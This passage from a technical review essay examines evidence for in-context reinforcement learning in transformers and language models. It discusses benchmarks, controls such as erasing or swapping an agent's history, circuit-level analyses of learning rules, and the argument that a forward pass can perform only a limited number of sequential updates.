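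The context does affect the model's actions. Polubarov and colleagues kept the current observation fixed, gave the model 0, 10, 100 or 500 steps of demonstration, and sampled 100 actions each time. The actions became less varied as the context grew. They point out that posterior sampling behaves this way, but a model that recognised a familiar task or copied the demonstrator would also become more certain. In the two domains where demonstrations clearly helped, robot arms and robot hands, the model did worse when it had to explore on its own. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that its ability to explore is still limited.

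### Unfamiliar teammates

A familiar environment can also become new when an agent has to work with an unfamiliar teammate. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) based their benchmark, ICRL4AHT, on a cooking game. Two agents share a kitchen, earning points for correct dishes and losing points for wrong ones. For each kitchen, the researchers recorded PPO agents learning to work with 80 different teammates, all trained by reinforcement learning. They trained several kinds of model on these histories, then paired the models with hand-written teammates from four families. Teammates in the least capable family contributed very little, while those in the most capable could finish dishes alone.

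| Average return | Algorithm distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Offline reinforcement learning | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New teammates in a new kitchen | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The trained models were barely better than random with new teammates and worse than random in new kitchens. Their scores stayed flat over 100 episodes in almost every condition. Jing and colleagues tried larger networks, longer contexts, a recurrent memory and showing the model its teammate's actions, but none of these produced steady improvement.

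The results for individual kitchens show what went wrong, which the averages hide. In four of the six familiar kitchens, algorithm distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer had almost identical scores: 0 with each of the two weakest teammate families, 10 to 12 with the third, and 40 with the strongest. Random play with the strongest family scored between 35 and 40. The teammate seems to have earned nearly all of these points, so an agent that stood still would be a useful extra baseline. In a fifth kitchen, the two models averaged 5.5 and 9.1, against 0.2 for random play. They evidently knew something about cooking there, but their learning curves were flat, so they had learned it during training.

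Jing and colleagues conclude that current sequence models struggle to infer what kind of teammate they have, but too little variety in training could also explain the results. The models trained with 80 teammates, and OmniRL was almost unable to learn new tasks after training on 100, although the two problems are too different to compare closely. Running the same benchmark with several thousand teammates would help to decide between these explanations.

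### Goals moved from the centre to the edge

Researchers can also keep the task the same but move its goals and obstacles. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must collect rewards while keeping each episode's cost, for example from touching obstacles, within a budget. Their agent learned directly from reward and cost. In the grid and navigation tasks, goals and obstacles were towards the centre during training and towards the edge during testing. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues report that reward rose and cost fell as the agent's context grew.

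An agent that had memorised where goals tend to be would search the middle and fail this test, so the shift is a good control for memorised goal positions. It can't rule out goal-copying, which works wherever the goal is.

One baseline, algorithm distillation trained on artificial histories made by adding noise to a good policy, failed to adapt to the shift. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues blame a lack of varied behaviour in the data. In the noise distillation experiments, similar imitators had found new goals in Dark Room, but those goals were not all in a region left out of training. A noisy demonstrator follows a policy that already leads to its goal. If every training goal is near the centre, the demonstrator reaches the edge only by accident, and its histories contain no deliberate search for an imitator to copy.

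In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to that study, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) note that an imitator trained on histories from a real learning algorithm also performed poorly. It rarely reached the goal when steering a simulated car, and its return stayed below zero in every episode of two running tasks with a hidden speed limit. They replaced the learning algorithm with a teacher they designed. In the goal tasks, this teacher searches until it finds its first reward and then exploits what it has found, exploring more when more of its budget remains. A student that copies this teacher has learned to search and return because people wrote that procedure into its data. Success on edge goals would show that the procedure transfers, but not that the student had distilled a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

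The follow-up also adds a rule that works outside the network. The rule multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted cost, and raises λ after any episode that went over budget. Costs can therefore fall from one episode to the next even if the network learns nothing from its context. Kwon and colleagues made the right comparison by running the same kind of model with and without the rule. With the rule, average cost was lower in all five environments, and final return was lower in four.

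### Language models trained across episodes

Language models start a new game with much more knowledge than any of these agents. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained a language model to make better use of repeated attempts. Their method, ORBIT, gives an existing model three episodes of the same game, keeps all of them in its context, and rewards it for the number of episodes it wins. Under this reward, losing the first episode is worthwhile if the model learns enough to win the next two.

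Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested it on 256 instances each of two games that were not in this training, Maze and Mastermind. In Maze, the model sees only the squares next to it and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6, and learns after each guess how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place. The maze or code stays the same for all three episodes. As a baseline, they trained the same model on the same games but rewarded it for single episodes.

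| Success in the third episode | Original model | Single-episode training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each episode in both games, whereas the baseline's soon levelled off or fell. Lin and colleagues also trained models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models did much better in the third episode but only slightly better in the first, where the largest sometimes did worse. Better play at the first attempt therefore can't explain why larger models did so much better in the third.

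For Mastermind, a calculation confirms that the model used its earlier episodes. There are 120 possible codes. An agent with no memory of earlier episodes can win on its first guess for only one of them. A wrong first guess can get eight different responses. After any one of these, the agent can win with its second guess for one code, and with its third guess for at most eight more, one for each response to the second. That makes nine codes per response, except that three of the responses leave only two, three and six codes to begin with. The total is

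1 + (5 × 9) + 2 + 3 + 6 = 57.

Even a perfect player without memory would therefore win only 57 times in 120, or 47.5%. ORBIT won 59%.

But ORBIT may simply have used its memory to repeat a win, by entering the same code or following the same route in every later episode. Suppose an agent wins 27% of fresh attempts at Mastermind, which is the original model's success rate in the third episode, and always repeats a win. It fails in the third episode only if it has failed three times in a row, so its success rate is 1 − 0.73³, or 61%. The same calculation for Maze, starting from 22%, gives 1 − 0.78³, or 53%. These rates are close to ORBIT's 59% and 55%.

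The calculation is rough because it treats attempts as independent and all mazes as equally hard, but it shows that goal-copying could produce scores like these without any improvement in how the model plays. A better measure would be the success rate in the third episode, counting only games where the agent failed the first two. An agent that had learned from its mistakes would do better in those games than on a fresh attempt, but one that only repeats its wins would not.

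Lin and colleagues found some evidence of learning from failure. After losing its first maze, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new squares in the second episode, compared with 1.64 for the original model. But the single-episode baseline visited 4.11, so most of that increase didn't depend on training across episodes. In one maze they show, the model lost twice, noted which routes had failed, and won by trying another.

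Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 250 versions of Frozen Lake, a grid with a goal and holes that end the episode. The model couldn't see the map. They tested it on 50 new maps of the same sizes as in training, 3 to 5 squares a side. It reached the goal in about 10% of its early episodes, and they report that this rate rose by roughly 900%. It improved less on maps of 6 or 7 squares a side.

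The start of that curve is misleading because Rentschler and Roberts replaced the model's moves with random ones at the beginning of each test and gave the model control gradually over the first 20 episodes. Suppose random play reaches the goal 5% of the time, and a model that learns nothing from its context reaches it 80% of the time. The curve would still climb from 5% to 80% as the model took over. But without the random episodes, the model tended to repeat the same poor route, so its later success depended partly on what was in its context.

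A second experiment gives stronger evidence. After 30 episodes, when the model was choosing every move, Rentschler and Roberts changed the map without telling it. The score dropped, then recovered almost fully. The drop suggests that the model had been relying on what it knew about the old map, and the recovery suggests that it learned the new one even though its context still contained episodes from the old one.

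### Erasing and swapping the history

To show that an agent learns within a task, researchers need its score in the first episode, with the agent in full control. They can also erase its history between episodes. If the weights are fixed and the context is the agent's only memory, erasing the history makes every episode a first episode, so the two scores should agree. The scores will differ if something else changes over time, such as the random moves in Frozen Lake or the cost penalty that Kwon and colleagues adjust outside the network. In those cases, erasing the history shows how much of the improvement came from the context.

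To test what kind of information an agent used, researchers can swap its history, replacing its earlier episodes with the same number from another task, such as a different maze. Suppose an agent wins 30% of its first episodes and 55% of its third. If it still wins 55% with another maze's episodes in its context, it has benefited from general practice, perhaps by getting used to the format, rather than from learning this maze. A fall to 30% would mean that the improvement came from details of the maze. A fall below 30% would mean that the agent was applying details of the other maze to this one. Like corrupting the examples in a prompt, this control doesn't separate identification from learning, so researchers would still need unfamiliar tasks.

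Single-episode training, as in the ORBIT experiment, shows how much the model gains from ordinary practice at the training games. A standard algorithm given the same number of steps shows how much there was to learn. In Mastermind, a short program that guesses only codes consistent with every clue so far would almost always win the third episode, so 59% leaves much room for improvement. Lin and colleagues calculated optimal players for both of their test games.

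Tests of language models also need to account for what the model learned in pretraining. Maze and Mastermind were absent from ORBIT's training games, but the original model's pretraining data almost certainly covered both, and the prompts stated Mastermind's rules. Like Mastermind, Wordle, which was one of the training games, gives clues about which symbols are right and which are in the right place. Pretraining can supply a strategy for finding a randomly chosen code, so ORBIT may have taught the model to apply strategies it had already learned. The original model's low scores don't rule this out, because a model can fail to use a strategy it has learned. A stronger test would use a newly invented game, or a familiar one with its rules changed so that the usual strategy loses.

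The table shows which of these controls appear in each study's main experiments. A dash means that the control isn't among them.

| Study | First-episode score | Erased history | Swapped history | Single-episode training | Standard algorithm | Pretraining check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniRL | Yes | – | – | – | Yes, but step counts differ | Not needed |
| Vintix II | Training tasks only | Partly: empty or filled context | – | – | – | Not needed |
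| ICRL4AHT | Yes | – | – | – | – | Not needed |
| Safe in-context reinforcement learning | Yes | – | – | – | Partly: methods that update weights | Not needed |
| ORBIT | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes: optimal players | Partly: original model's score |
| Rentschler and Roberts | No: early moves were random | – | Partly: map changed during the test | – | – | – |

Erasing or swapping the history requires no further training, so researchers could add both controls to any of these studies by rerunning the trained model.

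## Looking inside the network for a learning rule

Erasing or swapping an agent's history shows what information the agent used, but not how it used it. Two networks can give the same answers but calculate them differently, so their answers may differ when the inputs change. Researchers can look inside a network for a quantity that a particular learning rule would need, such as a prediction error or a record of the current task. They can then change that quantity and check whether the outputs change as they would under that rule.

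### One gradient step in an attention layer

The closest match so far between a trained network and a known learning rule comes from linear regression. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked out weights that make a single attention layer perform one step of gradient descent.

An attention layer compares each position in its input with the others, by multiplying their numbers together, and adds up information from them according to the results. Standard layers rescale the comparisons so that they sum to 1. The layer in this construction skips that step, which makes it "linear". Each example occupies one position, which holds its input xᵢ and target yᵢ. The weights make the layer compare inputs and collect targets, so its prediction for a new input x is

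ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x),

where N is the number of examples and η a fixed number built into the weights. Gradient descent gives the same formula. If it starts from coefficients of zero and takes one step of size η on the average squared error (halved, by convention), its new coefficients are (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Multiplying these by x gives ŷ.

For example, the points (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) lie on a line of slope 0.5. With η = 0.4 and a new input of 3, the comparisons are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying these by the targets gives 1.5 and 6, which add up to 7.5. Multiplying the sum by 0.4/2 gives 1.5, the right answer.

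Training might not produce such weights even though they exist, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples, using new problems at every training step. On 10,000 test problems, the layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step. Once corrected for scale, the trained weights looked like the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets had the same loss.

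The trained layer's errors also grew along with those of gradient descent when the inputs went beyond their training range. This is more telling than a match on familiar problems, where many methods would succeed. If the two points above were (2, 1) and (4, 2), for example, one gradient descent step of the same size would estimate a slope of 2 instead of 0.5.

This match is less surprising than it sounds. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that a single linear attention layer can do no better than one such step on these problems, so successful training has to produce this formula. The formula is also the simple term that Turnbull and Simon's kernel machine learned early in training, without developing any features of its own.

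The match with gradient descent is looser in larger networks. Linear transformers with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. To reproduce the five-layer results, von Oswald and colleagues needed a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps and has ten parameters tuned to fit. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) reports a similar pattern in the weights of a three-layer network, which seemed to take a tiny first step and a large last one. With standard attention layers, the resemblance was even weaker.

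### From regression to language models

Those networks trained only on regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the results may not apply to language models, which train on ordinary text. They point out that more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed weight matrices would be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence, because only the products of certain matrices affect the output, and matrices with few zeros can have the same product as matrices with many.

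Shen and colleagues' test of example order is better. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order. When they put eight labelled news items in ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities changed with the order. The model's in-context answers also differed in other ways from its answers after fine-tuning on the same examples, and these differences varied with the dataset and the number of examples. These results count against the idea that this model's in-context learning is ordinary gradient descent. They don't rule out some other learning rule, particularly one that processes the examples in sequence.

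### Prediction errors in Llama

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn from the temporal-difference error, which compares what an agent expected from an action with what followed:

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The reward it just received is r, the new state is s′, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning adds a fraction of the error δ to Q(s, a). Suppose an agent expected 2 points from going left. It receives no reward, but arrives in a state where the best action is worth 5 points. With γ = 0.9, δ is 0 + 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so the agent raises its estimate for going left.

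Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this signal in Llama 3 70B, an open language model from 2024, while it worked on three problems written as text. The model represents each piece of text as a list of 8,192 numbers, in which many concepts overlap. To separate the concepts, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express such a list as a combination of a few features, one for each of Llama's 80 layers on each problem. They then searched for the features that best tracked the error an ordinary learning algorithm calculates, and set those features to zero.

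| Problem | What Llama had to do | Correlation with the error | Effect of setting the feature to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | Choose left or right twice to earn points, over 30 episodes | 0.58 | Fewer points, and choices less like Q-learning |
| 5-by-5 grid | Predict the moves of a Q-learning agent | 0.75 or more, in four features | Worse predictions |
| Hidden network | Predict the next word in a random walk among 15 linked words | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

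The hidden network had no rewards, so the error there was in predicting which words would come up later. A simpler learner would only count which word follows which, and its error signal would be how unexpected the next word was. Llama's features matched that signal much less well, with a correlation of at most 0.18.

Demircan and colleagues also ran a control in the grid, showing Llama the same moves with random rewards. Llama predicted the moves less accurately, so it was using the rewards and not just continuing a pattern of moves.

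The interventions show that the features matter, but not that they work as errors in a learning rule. Llama has the whole history in its prompt, so it could recalculate the value of each action every time without keeping a running estimate. A feature that responds to surprising outcomes would also correlate with the error, and removing it could also harm performance. Demircan and colleagues found that multiplying the feature by −10 in the two-step game made later layers track action values less well, as expected if errors are used to update values. A more specific test would raise the feature after a single outcome and check whether Llama then favours the preceding action by about as much as the formula predicts.

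Their control was also rather weak. They set to zero the features least correlated with the error, which had little effect on Llama's choices or predictions. But those features may rarely be active, and if so, removing them would change little whatever they represent. A fairer control would remove features that are as active as the error-related ones but unrelated to the error. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model in this depth and did not trace how the signals arise.

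### Circuits for recognising and for estimating

In a small transformer, researchers can trace the whole calculation. Each of the four reference predictors that Gibson and colleagues used for Markov chains either recalls a training chain or estimates the probabilities afresh, and uses either single states or pairs of neighbouring states. To find out how the transformer carries out each strategy, the team replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that affected the predictions formed a different circuit for each strategy.

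The circuit for estimating from pairs works on any chain. Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. The first attention layer gives each position a copy of the state before it. The second layer finds the positions whose copied state is A, the current state, and averages the states at those positions, which are B, C and B. The transformer therefore predicts B with a probability of about two-thirds and C with about one-third.

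The circuit for recalling a chain also starts by collecting pairs, but it then encodes every pair and averages the codes over the whole sequence instead of searching for matches. It combines this average, a list of numbers called a task vector, with the current state to retrieve the stored probabilities. To test this account, Gibson and colleagues ran the transformer on a sequence from one training chain and replaced its task vector with one from another chain. The transformer then predicted according to the second chain, although its input still came from the first. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because the swap produced the specific predictions that the account implies.

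However, finding a task vector doesn't show that a model is only choosing among stored tasks. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that had this circuit but no way to search for matches. After training on many chains, it predicted new ones about as well as the best general predictor, provided that its task vector had at least roughly 100 numbers, enough to hold a complete table of transitions among the ten states. After training on few chains, it memorised them even when the vector was large enough to hold the whole table. So researchers also need to find out what the vector contains. In the transformer that memorised its training chains, the vector mainly encoded how probable each of those chains was.

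### The limit on sequential updates

All of these circuits are short, whereas an algorithm such as PPO can make a very long series of updates, each building on the last. The critic in the dispute over accelerated PPO argues that no imitator with fixed weights could reproduce such a series in practice. Suppose a transformer trains on the record of a Q-learning network that learns the video game Breakout from scratch. When the transformer then plays by itself, only its internal activity can change, so that activity would have to simulate millions of changes to the other network's weights. The critic accepts that activity can imitate a few updates, as in the regression experiments, but not millions.

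Someone replying to the critic made the argument more precise. A transformer with D layers can perform at most on the order of D sequential updates in one forward pass, the single run through the network that produces each output. A longer context doesn't help, because the layers process all positions in parallel and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Each update that depends on the previous one therefore needs at least one more layer. By this estimate, a model with 80 layers could perform perhaps tens of updates, and certainly not millions.

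The limit applies to updates performed one after another, and some algorithms have shortcuts. In linear regression, 1,024 identical gradient steps amount to raising a matrix to the 1,024th power, which takes only ten squarings. A transformer can also calculate UCB's counts and averages for all the machines in parallel. No similar shortcut is known for training a deep network. The argument is therefore much stronger against distilling PPO than against distilling UCB, which may partly explain why bandits provide the best evidence for algorithm distillation.

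The limit also affects what an imitator is likely to learn instead. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, write the ideal imitator's policy as

π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) P(a | x, M),

where x is the history so far, a the next action and M a possible task. They interpret this as inferring the task and then acting as the source algorithm would in it. But the source algorithm isn't told the task either. If x is its complete history, its next action depends on x alone, so P(a | x, M) is the same for every task and the formula reduces to the source algorithm itself. Inferring the task helps only if the imitator sees just part of the history or can't carry out the source's calculation. Both are likely for a transformer distilling PPO, and working out the goal and then acting like a trained agent may be the closest approximation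 it can reach.

### Text, stored activity and recurrent memory

Defenders of transformers reply that a model can add sequential steps by generating text. Each word it writes goes back in at the lowest layer, so writing 10,000 words allows a model with 80 layers up to 800,000 steps. In Abedsoltan and colleagues' parity tasks, transformers solved unseen tasks only when they wrote out intermediate answers. However, the upper layers can pass their results back to the lower layers only through the choice of a word, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 words. An agent that can only choose among five actions passes back at most just over 2 bits per step, not counting what it learns from the results of its actions.

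The critic doubts that more text would help with a truly new subject. The model processes its notes with the same weights it used on the textbook, so if it can't understand the textbook, it won't understand its notes either.

Another reply is that transformers store their internal activity for earlier positions and reuse it later, so new concepts could build up there much as they do in updated weights. This adds memory but not depth, because at each layer a new position can read only what earlier positions had computed by that layer. Results from the top layers can reach the bottom ones only through generated text. The two replies are more convincing together. A model might write an explanation that its lower layers can process easily, and the stored activity for it could then support later steps. Reinforcement learning might train a model to write such explanations, though one defender of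 the idea expects that to be inefficient.

Recurrent designs avoid the limit because they keep updating an internal state. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses a recurrent network to learn how to keep learning from new data, but a comparison with methods built on pretrained models showed that it still needs scaling up. Ma and colleagues' Recurrent Algorithm Distillation, from September 2026, adds a compressed long-term memory to the usual transformer. When recent history fills the transformer's context, a second transformer condenses that history and the old memory into a new memory of fixed size. Each memory builds on the last, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the history.

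Ma and colleagues tested this on a bandit problem with an interruption. The agent pulled machines 50 times, went through irrelevant steps with random actions and no rewards, and then had 50 more pulls. The training histories came from UCB and had 50 irrelevant steps. Ordinary algorithm distillation with a short context forgot what it had learned and had to explore again. With a long context, it handled 50 irrelevant steps but did much worse with 100 or 200. The recurrent version matched UCB at both longer delays.

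This shows that the memory lasts longer than training required, but it doesn't show that the agent can keep learning for longer. The agent had 100 useful pulls in both training and testing, so it never had to make more updates than in its training histories. In Key-to-Door, the source algorithm was far from optimal, which Ma and colleagues say held back both the recurrent and the ordinary version.

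### Running longer and withholding a subject

To test the serial argument directly, researchers could train an imitator on a million steps of another agent's learning, then let it continue for ten million with a context long enough to hold everything. The critic predicts that the imitator would stop improving where the original agent would not. A plateau could have other causes, so the researchers should also compare networks with similar numbers of weights but different numbers of layers, with and without recurrent memory. If sequential depth is the problem, the deeper and recurrent networks should improve for longer.

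A learning rule can also become unstable when it runs for more steps than it did in training. Von Oswald and colleagues took the attention layer they had trained to make one update and applied it repeatedly. Its errors soon grew out of control, and so did those of gradient descent with the same step size. When they scaled each update down to 75%, both kept improving for 50 steps. An imitator that fails over many steps may therefore have learned a usable rule with the wrong step size.

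For language models, the critic proposes removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from the pretraining text. Researchers would then put linear algebra textbooks in the trained model's context and ask questions that the books don't answer directly. The critic expects the model to fail, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and a forward pass has too few layers to build all this from nothing.

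To support the argument, the critic says mathematicians seem to agree that language models have not come up with useful new concepts. That premise is now in doubt. "The Mathocalypse" (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. But the critic's argument is about what a model can learn by imitation alone, and the proof doesn't show that, because OpenAI's reasoning models also train by reinforcement learning and generate long chains of reasoning.

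Withholding linear algebra from a model trained only to predict text would isolate this better. Removing only that subject would be hard, because so much of physics, statistics and computing depends on it. The model might fail because it lacks that other material, so researchers should withhold the same amount of unrelated technical text from a second model. They should train a third further on the textbooks, to test whether changing the weights works when reading the textbooks does not.

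Testing with an invented subject would take fewer resources. Researchers could write a textbook of made-up definitions, each building on the one before, and ask questions that require 5, 50 or 500 of them in a row. If sequential depth is the limit, a model that has to answer immediately should fail once the chain gets long enough, and a deeper model should handle longer chains. Researchers could then let the model write out intermediate steps and measure how much of the lost ability this restores.
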